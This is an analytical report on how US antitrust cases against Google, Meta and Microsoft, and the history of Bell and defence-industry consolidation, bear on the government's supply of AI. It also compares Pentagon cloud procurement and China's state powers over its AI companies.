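The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, before the chatbots that the case now covers existed. The nine-week trial took place in the autumn of 2023 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. Google had paid billions of dollars to browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default. These contracts kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve their own search engines.

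In November 2024, under President Biden, the Justice Department proposed barring Google from owning any interest in its search rivals or in competing AI products that answer queries. The proposal would have forced Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. GZERO Media's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI* put Google's investment at $3 billion, for about 10 per cent of the company.

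The department dropped the demand on 7 March 2025. Its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) cites new evidence suggesting that a ban could have "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department still worried that Google would use its money to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of future deals instead. The law firm Mintz (2025) linked the change to the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI. That may be part of the explanation, but the department was not lenient with Google in general, since the same filing demanded that Google sell its Chrome browser.

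Anthropic objected to the notice requirement too. According to MLex's *Anthropic intervention bid in US DOJ's Google search case 'moot,' agency says* (2025), the Justice Department told the court that Anthropic's "highly speculative and generalized hope" of more money from Google did not entitle it to join the case. In April, Perlman's *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* (2025) reported that Mehta had refused to hear Anthropic on the matter.

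Five months later, Mehta rejected the notice requirement itself. It would have made Google wait 30 days before completing investments and partnerships too small for ordinary merger review, which in 2025 began at $126.4 million. He explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September that Google's violation had not involved any acquisition or joint venture.

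The search case therefore never changed what Google owned. Anthropic faced the possible loss of a major investor for more than three months, but the harm it feared was a claim made in litigation rather than a measured effect. In October 2025, seven weeks after Mehta's ruling, Anthropic announced a deal to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. The judgment has no terms on computing power that could have prevented the deal.

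### How the search remedies treat AI

Nobody testified at the 2023 trial that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. By the 2025 remedies hearing, generative AI had become a central issue. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, which he attributed to people using AI apps. Mehta decided that chatbots and search engines overlap enough for the remedies to cover both, and that Google must not promote Gemini with the methods it had used for search.

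He refused to order the sale of Chrome or, as a fallback, of the Android operating system, because Google had not used either to impose its illegal restraints. Google may keep paying to have its products installed or set as defaults. He concluded that a ban on such payments would substantially harm consumers and the companies that receive the payments.

However, the *Final Judgment* of 5 December (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) restricts what Google can ask for in return. Google cannot require a phone maker to install Gemini to get Google's app store, or pay a company to keep competing chatbots off its devices. Agreements to distribute Gemini or make it the default may last no longer than a year. May (2025) reported in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google* that Mehta had declined Google's request for "relaxed" rules on its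 AI products.

Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors. They can buy, at marginal cost, a list of the pages in its search index and information about when Google found and last visited them. They can also get some of the user data that Google uses in its systems for ranking results. Google does not have to hand over its algorithms or its finished language models.

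These competitors can also license Google's search results for five years. In the first year they may use the results for up to 40 per cent of their American queries. That limit then falls, to give them a reason to build their own search technology.

Search results matter to AI companies because a model's training data soon go out of date. A chatbot can look up recent web pages and base its answer on them, which engineers call grounding. OpenAI once sought a partnership with Google to get search results for this purpose, but Google declined. Under the judgment, OpenAI could get the results even if Google did not want to supply them. But the licence covers only queries from human users in the United States, so it may be of little use for agents that run many searches on their own.

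The Justice Department wanted the rules to cover anything that used generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. In a further opinion issued with the judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta limited the rules to products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics.

Mehta rejected two other proposals that could have affected AI development more directly, ruling that neither was closely enough connected to the violation. One would have let website publishers keep their content out of the training data for Google's models. The other would have stopped Google from favouring its own products on Android, for example through AICore, the software that runs a small version of Gemini on the phone.

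The judgment in the Google search case contains no rules on selling AI to the government. It mentions national security only in defining which competitors qualify for Google's data, where it excludes any company that poses a national security risk. It does not define such a risk, and the Justice Department helps decide who qualifies. Judge Mehta wanted firms like Anthropic to be eligible, but the Pentagon has since labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Nobody is known to have used the exclusion against Anthropic, but it could allow the company's dispute with the military to affect whether it gets Google's data.

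### What changed in practice

The lawsuit led Google to loosen its contracts before the court ordered it to. Google let phone makers choose search engines for each device separately and made clear that AI apps did not count as rival search services. A few weeks before the remedies trial, it wrote to three Android partners, waiving terms that had limited how they could install and promote other companies' AI assistants. These changes removed an obstacle for AI companies. AT&T, for example, had worried that adding an assistant from Perplexity, an AI search company, might breach its agreement with Google.

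It is harder to show that Google's search monopoly was holding back its AI rivals. In a May 2025 brief, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) argued that without the remedies it sought, Google would use its advantage in search to stifle competition in generative AI. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected that Mehta's decision left Google free to extend its monopoly into AI. Some evidence supports this view. For instance, Google's Gemini app can use parts of the company's search system that are unavailable to outside customers.

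But the market figures before the court showed little evidence that this had happened yet, so the department was mostly making a prediction. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85 per cent of the American chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini and 3 per cent for Claude. Apple had also begun building ChatGPT into its devices that month, despite its search agreement with Google. The market figures are two years old and cover only consumer chatbots, so they do not show what Google could do later.

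There is also no public measure of how much the data-sharing rules have helped AI companies. In October 2026 the parties were still arguing about how to carry out the judgment, and Google complained that the enforcers wanted more than Mehta had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing how accurately a rival chatbot answers questions about recent events with and without Google's results.

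The appeal could still change the judgment. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the enforcers wanted the D.C. Circuit to uphold the finding against Google but reverse the decision that lets it keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its illegal gains. Google wants the court to overturn the whole finding, arguing that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

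### Google's advertising business and Meta

A separate case concerns the technology used to sell advertising space on other companies' websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, found that Google had illegal monopolies in this technology too. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, explains that Google had unlawfully tied its advertising exchange, AdX, to the software that publishers use to manage their advertising space, and had manipulated auctions in its own favour. The government wanted Google to sell both the exchange and the software.

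On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order a sale, which she called "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*), and instead ordered changes to how the business operates. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she also rejected a demand to publish the code for Google's advertising auctions. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Google has appealed and that website publishers want their own trial against it in New York to go ahead in the meantime.

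The advertising case would affect AI only if the changes cut Google's advertising profits, leaving the company less to spend on data centres and models. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

The case against Meta could have mattered more for AI. The FTC accused Meta of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to remove them as competitors, and wanted it to sell both. Meta gets its AI to users mainly through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to testimony in the Google search case. Without two of them, it would have lost much of its audience. The FTC did not seek control of Meta's models or computing power. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently has a monopoly, partly because TikTok and YouTube compete with it. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

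In September 2026, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* described the Justice Department and the FTC as "0-3" in their efforts to break up large technology companies, presumably counting both Google cases and the Meta case. The cases against Amazon, over online shopping, and Apple, over smartphones, have yet to go to trial. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and a cloud supplier to the Pentagon.

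### Investigations of Microsoft and AI partnerships

The antitrust inquiry most relevant to government supply is the FTC's broad investigation of Microsoft, which began in late 2024, covering cloud computing, software licences, cybersecurity products and AI. ProPublica reported in 2025 that investigators were interested in how Microsoft bundles its office software with security and cloud services, which had helped it win federal business from competitors. An order against this bundling could make it easier for agencies to buy AI from other companies, but the FTC is not known to have sued.

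The commission's staff also used compulsory orders to study how cloud companies invest in AI developers. Their January 2025 report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The cloud companies invested billions of dollars, and the developers agreed to spend much of it on their investors' cloud services. Some investors also got a share of revenue, a say in certain decisions or access to confidential technical information.

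The staff warned that the partnerships could make it costly for a developer to change cloud providers and harder for other start-ups to get chips and engineers. The staff did not conclude that any partnership was illegal, and a staff report cannot force anyone to change a contract. British regulators examined several of the same partnerships and decided that they did not count as mergers under British law.

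The companies have since changed some of these terms themselves. In October 2025 Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could serve American national security customers through any cloud provider. This probably widened the government's choice of suppliers more than any of the antitrust cases did. Antitrust law may have played an indirect part, because The Wall Street Journal had reported in June that OpenAI's executives were considering accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, but there is no public evidence that this is why Microsoft agreed.

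### Hiring a company's staff instead of buying it

Large technology companies also get most of what they want from start-ups without a formal merger. They hire a start-up's leaders and researchers and pay to license its technology, leaving a smaller company that is still formally independent. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and agreed to pay the company about $650 million. That August, Google paid about $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI, whose co-founder Noam Shazeer then helped lead the work on Gemini. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive.

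Companies generally have to report a purchase of voting shares or assets above the size threshold and wait before completing it. Hiring people does not count as such a purchase, and neither, usually, does buying a licence that a start-up can also sell to others. Google's payment to Windsurf was 19 times the 2025 threshold, but the size of a payment does not trigger a review on its own.

The agencies can still investigate such a deal afterwards. Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection as a merger but cleared it in September 2024. No American order is known to have undone one of these deals. The deals have changed who develops frontier models more directly than any court judgment has, since Google gained a leader for Gemini through one of them.

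### Action in Europe and China

European authorities have done more than American courts to control how AI products reach users. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new terms that would have kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp, and Meta exempted Italian users when the terms took effect the next month. In January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest online platforms, to specify how Google must give other AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. Mehta had refused to impose a similar rule in the United States. Neither European measure concerns model training or military sales.

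China's competition authority announced an inquiry into Google in February 2025, as new American tariffs took effect, and reportedly dropped it that September. The same month, it preliminarily found that NVIDIA had broken the conditions attached to an earlier acquisition. According to the White House, China agreed in November 2025 to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade deal. Neither inquiry is known to have changed an American company's AI products or investments, and their timing suggests that China used them at least partly as leverage in trade negotiations.

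## Does antitrust enforcement weaken a state's AI supply or strengthen it?

There is little evidence that antitrust enforcement has weakened the American government's supply of AI. No court has yet made a frontier AI company smaller, so the best evidence comes from older cases. After two antitrust settlements with the Bell telephone monopoly, invention by other companies increased by more than Bell's fell. The Pentagon had warned both times that a break-up would endanger national defence. The Pentagon's own purchasing decisions have probably affected its number of AI suppliers more than the courts have.

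### The argument for national champions

A national champion is a company that a government protects or favours because it expects the country to benefit from the company's size. The argument for national champions in AI is that building frontier models takes enormous scale, which only very large companies have. On this view, antitrust enforcement reduces that scale by making them sell businesses or give up revenue, and companies in rival countries, above all China, then move ahead.

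People have made similar arguments since at least the 1970s, when Walter Wriston, the president of Citibank, asked "What is the public good of knocking IBM off?" while Europe and Japan were protecting their own computer companies. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which included a suggested answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Kent Walker of Google wrote in November 2024 that the Justice Department's proposals in the search case would discourage investment in AI and harm America's technological leadership.

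Former security officials have made the argument too. Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) reported that twelve of them, including former defence secretary Leon Panetta, had urged Congress to pause a package of antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies. They warned that the bills "would degrade critical R&D priorities" (Disruptive Competition Project's *Former Intel, Defense Officials*, 2021). A second group, including James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, asked only that the committees on defence, intelligence and homeland security review such bills first (TechNet's *Former Cabinet Secretaries, CIA Directors, Military Leaders and Other National Security Officials*).

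Zuckerberg and Walker were defending their own companies. The American Economic Liberties Project (2021) and other antimonopoly groups objected that several of the officials had financial and other direct ties to the technology companies. The two websites that publicised the letters also belong to trade associations representing those companies. These interests don't make the officials' argument wrong, but it is a prediction, and it remains untested because Congress never passed the bills. The officials themselves asked for "more deliberate analysis" in their letter, according to TechNet's *Sen. Feinstein Is Right to Raise National Security Concerns About Anti-Innovation Bill*.

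### The reply from Khan and Wu

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024) that protecting dominant companies makes a country weaker. Her example was black powder, an explosive used in mortar shells and Tomahawk missiles. In 2021 an explosion destroyed the only factory in North America that made it.

Khan also argued that a national champion's interests can differ from its government's. In the 1990s Boeing lobbied Congress to end its annual review of China's trading rights, because it wanted to sell more aircraft there. China made some orders conditional on American policy. A company with no domestic rival also has less reason to improve its products, and Khan thinks this happened to Boeing after it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

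Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who later advised Biden on competition, had made a similar historical argument in response to Facebook in 2018. Japan and Europe protected their national champions, while the United States sued IBM and the telephone company AT&T, and new American industries grew up around both companies.

ITIF's *Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as National Champion* (2024) replies that the world market for large airliners has traditionally supported only two producers, and that the evidence on IBM and AT&T is contested. ITIF receives money from large technology companies, but its point about airliners is a good one, because a regulator cannot create five firms in a market that can support only two. AI is not yet such a market, though it could become one if training costs keep rising as fast as they have.

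### Where the champion argument is weak

Frontier AI needs scale in money and computing power, but a company can have both without a monopoly. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without owning a dominant search engine, phone operating system or social network.

They did need large companies, however. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied much of their early money and computing power, so a ban on such investments could have reduced the number of frontier developers. The Justice Department gave a similar reason when it stopped asking a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Restricting such investments is probably the most realistic way enforcement could damage the AI supply, and the enforcers avoided it.

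Whether enforcement reduces scale depends on the remedy. Forcing Google to sell a profitable business could have reduced its spending on AI, but the orders against the company so far do not apply to its laboratories, chips or data centres.

Stopping a merger is different again, because the company keeps everything it already has. In 2021 the FTC sued to prevent the chipmaker Nvidia from buying Arm, a chip designer, for $40 billion, and the companies abandoned the deal. Even without Arm, Nvidia remained the leading maker of AI chips, though that doesn't prove the merger would have been harmful.

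The last step assumes that foreign rivals face no comparable restrictions. But Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution pointed out that China regulates its own digital platforms, according to News Media Alliance's *Intelligence Officials Express Concern Over Big Tech Breakup*. The argument also assumes that a loss at one American company is a loss to the country. If other American companies more than make up for that loss, foreign rivals gain nothing.

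### The Pentagon's defence of Bell before 1956

The Bell System is the best historical test because it was a research leader, a monopolist and a major military supplier. Its parent company, AT&T, controlled telephone networks, Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor, and the manufacturer Western Electric. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three competing companies.

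The Pentagon intervened for AT&T. Bell Labs had helped develop radar in the Second World War, and AT&T now built missiles and ran Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons facility. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how AT&T used the Pentagon's support to get the case frozen in 1952, on the grounds that the Korean War effort needed the company. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson later wrote to the attorney general that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

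The Justice Department dropped the break-up and settled with Bell in January 1956. The settlement, a consent decree, required Bell to license 7,820 existing patents royalty-free and barred it from entering businesses outside telecommunications. Bell had previously charged licensees between 1 and 6 per cent of their net sales.

Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by comparing Bell's patents with others from the same year and technical field that inventors had previously cited equally often. New patents had to cite the earlier inventions they built on, so citations are a rough measure of later invention. Over the next five years, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000 citations. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 per cent, and those by large, old companies by about 6 per cent. Bell built on its own patents less than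 before, but this drop was smaller than the gain elsewhere.

Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, credited the government's lawsuit against AT&T with letting the independent chip industry "really get started". History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* gives the decree less credit, because AT&T already licensed its technology freely, including the transistor. But AT&T may have licensed the transistor so widely because the government was suing it.

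The gains appeared only outside telecommunications equipment. Bell still owned the local telephone companies, which kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones, so a competitor that used Bell's inventions still could not reach Bell's customers. An AI company that gets Google's search data could have the same problem if phone makers refused to install its chatbot. This is a good reason for the search judgment to cover distribution as well as data.

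### The 1984 break-up

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and the Pentagon again objected. In February 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that the control of strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network. In April his deputy asked the Justice Department to drop the case. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) quotes a Pentagon paper from that June predicting that a breakup would have "a lethal long-term effect" on the nation's ability to rely on the telephone network. Pentagon staff had written the paper with help from AT&T, whose lawyers then used it as evidence in court.

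William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused to drop the case. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the break-up took effect two years later.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patenting in fields where Bell had been active with patenting in similar fields where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields (margin of error 7 to 31 per cent). Bell's successor companies filed about 24 per cent fewer than they otherwise would have, but the number of important inventions they made didn't fall. The local companies also became freer to choose suppliers, and the share of equipment they bought from Western Electric fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

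If the 1984 breakup of Bell increased innovation, the Pentagon's lobbying in the 1950s may have delayed some of that gain by almost thirty years. But patents don't show whether the telephone network would have worked in a nuclear crisis, which was the Pentagon's main worry. Bolling, an army colonel who specialised in communications, thought it was a serious loss to no longer have one company that could plan and restore the whole network, though the foreword to his book suggests that competition might eventually make military communications better than ever. The government also partly replaced central management in 1984 by setting up a centre where rival carriers could plan for emergencies together.

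For AI, Bolling's concern applies most when a company is forced to separate products that the military uses together. If a court split Google's cloud business from its AI laboratory, for instance, the Pentagon would need to keep Gemini running on classified networks during the change. It could ask for a long transition without opposing the split.

More recently, the Pentagon also defended a dominant supplier, the chip designer Qualcomm, when the FTC sued it over its licensing practices. The department argued that the country depended on the company's leading position in mobile technology. R Street Institute's *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, a brief supporting the FTC, argued that a company's interest in maximising royalties does not always match the national interest. An appeals court ruled for Qualcomm in 2020, so it remains unknown whether the remedy would have harmed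 defence.

### Defence mergers after 1993

American defence manufacturing shows what can happen when a government encourages consolidation. In 1993 the deputy defense secretary, William Perry, told industry executives at a dinner that the shrinking budget could not support all their companies. Many mergers followed. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that contract directly with the government for major systems, fell from 51 to 5.

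| Type of weapon or equipment | American suppliers in 1990 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 1 |

The department now regards this as a danger. With so few suppliers, it says, a shortage at one can interrupt production, and the others have less reason to innovate. It also complains of "vendor-lock", in which a manufacturer that owns the technical data for a weapon may be the only one able to repair or upgrade it. The department promised to support the FTC and the Justice Department in investigating defence mergers that threaten its interests.

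However, the same report acknowledges that studies have found no strong link between consolidation and higher prices. This weakens a central claim of the case against champions, at least for weapons, though consolidation may still hurt the Pentagon in other ways, for example by slowing delivery. It is also hard to know how many of the 51 firms would have survived without mergers. Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* points out that a submarine yard can cost billions of dollars, which deters new companies whatever the antitrust authorities do.

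Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that dominance in the AI market carries risks already seen in the defence industry. But the Pentagon is often the only customer for a missile, so a cut in its budget can put a manufacturer out of business, while AI companies earn most of their money from civilians, who can support several suppliers without defence spending. The Pentagon therefore has less reason to accept consolidation in AI than it did in missiles.

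### From one cloud supplier to four

The Pentagon tried relying on a single supplier for cloud computing. In July 2018 it invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which Google decided not to pursue that October. One company was to provide cloud services for both classified and unclassified work, for up to $10 billion, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, and Amazon challenged the award in court.

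The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying that the long-delayed contract no longer met its needs (Nix and Capaccio 2021, *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft*). Its acting technology chief said it had an "urgent, unmet requirement" for a cloud with several suppliers (Air Force Sustainment Center, *DOD Aims for New Enterprise-Wide Cloud by 2022*). Part of the problem was that the whole contract went to one company, which gave the losers a strong reason to sue.

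The Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, or JWCC. At first it thought only Microsoft and Amazon could meet its requirements, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Pentagon Cancels JEDI, Looks to New Cloud Contract*. But in December 2022, almost four and a half years after it first invited bids on JEDI, it chose Google and Oracle as well. The four companies now compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total.

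Competition for orders has not produced equal shares. Amazon and Microsoft, the two companies the Pentagon originally thought capable, have received 55 and 28 per cent of the roughly $1 billion committed so far, or 83 per cent together, while Oracle and Google have shared the other 17 per cent (Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026)). The $1 billion is a cautious figure, since Perez's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* cites officials who put total orders above $3.9 billion. Still, Oracle and Google gained experience of military cloud work, and both joined the May 2026 agreements for AI on classified networks.

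The next version can run for up to ten years and has a ceiling of $21.6 billion. Washington Technology reports that a companion contract, planned for 2027, will reserve one tier for "commercial innovators and small businesses". The Pentagon made all these changes as a customer, without an antitrust order.

### Why a second supplier may not be enough

A customer can have several suppliers to choose from and still suffer from vendor lock-in. In a hypothetical example, an agency needs an AI model for two more years. A rival offers an equally good model for $8 million a year, but to switch, the agency would have to rewrite its prompts, retest its software and get new security approvals.

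| | Switching costs $5 million | Switching costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Two years with the rival, including the switch | 2 × $8m + $5m = $21m | 2 × $8m + $1m = $17m |
| Most the current supplier can charge per year | $10.5m | $8.5m |

In the first case, the current supplier can charge $2.5 million a year more than its rival before the agency would save money by switching. Adding another rival at the same price would not change that amount. Better interfaces would lower the cost of switching, which would save the agency up to $2 million a year even if it never switched.

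The burden of a switching cost also depends on how long the agency uses the new model. Over five years, a $5 million switch would add only $1 million a year. But frontier models become outdated quickly, so an agency may want to switch again long before then. This makes portability especially valuable for AI.

A supplier can also use this advantage to insist on terms instead of charging more. The Pentagon calls that a veto. Easier switching would weaken it, but would also weaken limits that many Americans support, such as Anthropic's restrictions on domestic surveillance. People who want to keep those limits cannot rely on competition, since a customer can move to a supplier with fewer restrictions.

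### Rules on competition and portability

The White House Office of Management and Budget already tells civilian agencies to avoid lock-in. Its 2025 memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asks them to consider whether they can move their data and connect different systems. The memorandum does not cover AI bought for national security systems, so it has little direct effect on the Pentagon's classified work.

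A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, would go further in defence. When they first introduced it in December 2024, Warren complained that "all of our eggs are in one giant Silicon Valley basket", MeriTalk reported. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025) would require a competitive process for every purchase of cloud services, data infrastructure or large AI models. The Pentagon would have to favour technology that works across several clouds unless that was infeasible or dangerous. Large suppliers would need permission to train commercial products on government data, and the military would report each year on concentration in the AI market.

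Requiring a competition every time could slow urgent purchases, and the bill lets officials make exceptions only to its data rules. Its portability provisions would probably reduce lock-in more than its competition rule, because even a fair competition tends to favour the current supplier if moving to another costs millions.

In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms that reduce dependence on companies' proprietary information, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. GAO, Congress's audit office, says that long-standing problems in federal purchasing, including access to data rights and competition, also affect AI.

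Pentagon officials have also begun to ask for portability. Defense One quotes Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, as saying that officials want cloud companies to make their services connect with one another. Oracle would benefit because it has a small share of the Pentagon's cloud spending and would draw new customers mainly from larger rivals.

### Do antitrust cases make companies more eager to please?

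A company facing an antitrust case has a reason to make itself useful to the military, because defence officials may then speak up for it. AT&T benefited from this in the 1950s, when the Pentagon defended the company by citing its military work. President Truman had asked AT&T to run Sandia in May 1949, four months after his Justice Department sued it. But the government made the request, so the timing doesn't prove that AT&T took the job to influence the case.

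Google may have a similar incentive today. In April 2026, while awaiting a ruling on whether it must sell part of its advertising business, it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose. If antitrust pressure influenced that decision, enforcement helped the Pentagon get better terms. But it would also have weakened trust in Google somewhat, because employees and customers would have reason to wonder whether the company accepted the terms to protect itself in court.

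The pattern among suppliers does not show whether antitrust enforcement weakens or strengthens a state's AI supply. OpenAI and xAI accepted terms similar to Google's without facing a government antitrust suit, and Google had been moving towards military work for years. Anthropic, which refused, faced no such suit either. This is consistent with the idea that companies without a case find it easier to refuse, but one refusal is far too little evidence to test it. Google also received no obvious leniency for its agreement, since government lawyers were still asking an appeals court for tougher search remedies in July.

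Records of how Google's executives discussed the Pentagon deal and the antitrust cases would be better evidence, as would records of any contact between defence officials and the Justice Department. Researchers could also compare the terms companies accepted before and after a lawsuit began or ended. If firms under threat repeatedly gave up limits that similar firms kept, and became less accommodating once their cases ended, that would be strong evidence that antitrust pressure was responsible.

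## Does China's government get more from its AI companies?

China's government has more control over its AI companies than the American government has over its own, but public evidence does not show that it gets more usable military AI from them. It can demand data, stop engineers from travelling and undo a foreign takeover, and no leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused its own government's terms for military work, as Anthropic did. But the Chinese military can get many of the country's best models without compelling anyone, because their developers release them with open weights. The military's procurement notices show what it wants to buy, but seldom whether the product works.

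### The state's powers over AI companies

The best-known tool is military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military development. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods. President Hu Jintao introduced its present form in 2007. Under Xi Jinping it has aimed to bring civilian technology to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and to let more companies compete for defence contracts. Officials now use the term less in public, though their goals seem unchanged.

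The policy works largely through incentives, most of which resemble those used in American defence procurement. Registered military suppliers get subsidies and prestige, and a company that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for better-paid work that is never advertised. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also mentions tax breaks for civilian firms that adapt their products to military use.

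The intelligence and data laws are more coercive. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to hand over data that police and state security bodies need for national security. The US Department of Homeland Security, quoted in The Federalist's *AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data To Red China* (2025), reads the first law as binding all Chinese firms. The law limits the duty to cooperation "in accordance with law", but a company that thought a demand unlawful would have little hope of defeating the security services in a Chinese court. These laws are more useful for getting information, such as chat logs, than for getting technology, because an official can't improve a company's model by ordering it to hand something over.

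The Communist Party also operates inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. In some private firms the party committee may mostly organise study sessions, while in others its secretary is a senior executive. Outsiders can rarely tell how much influence a committee has over products or customers.

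Small state shareholdings give officials a more formal role. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. An investment fund linked to the internet regulator bought a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in early 2023. People often call these stakes "golden shares" because their rights are out of proportion to their size. Both subsidiaries handled online media, so the government probably wanted influence over content more than over military AI.

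In 2026 the government tightened travel controls on some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, who now need official approval to go abroad, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a Bloomberg report from May. The authorities chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank. China had long restricted nuclear scientists and managers of state firms in this way, but seldom private employees. By September some spouses and children of those newly restricted also needed approval, even for short trips, according to a later Bloomberg report relayed by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*.

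New national rules took effect that month. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the government may stop citizens from leaving the country if they violate rules on importing or exporting technology. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the offences could be "vaguely defined and easily adjusted". *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes alarm among ordinary citizens and foreign businesses.

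The government can also stop a company from being sold abroad. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency prohibited the deal, worth about $2 billion, in a one-line statement (Crellin 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou 2026) says this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under review rules that date from 2021. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular legal entity, which suggests that moving a company's headquarters does not prevent the government from blocking its sale. The authorities had also barred two founders from leaving China during the investigation.

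### What military contract notices show

McFaul and colleagues provide the broadest public evidence on who sells AI to the PLA. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. Their definition of AI was broad enough to include drones, simulators and logistics systems as well as language models. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

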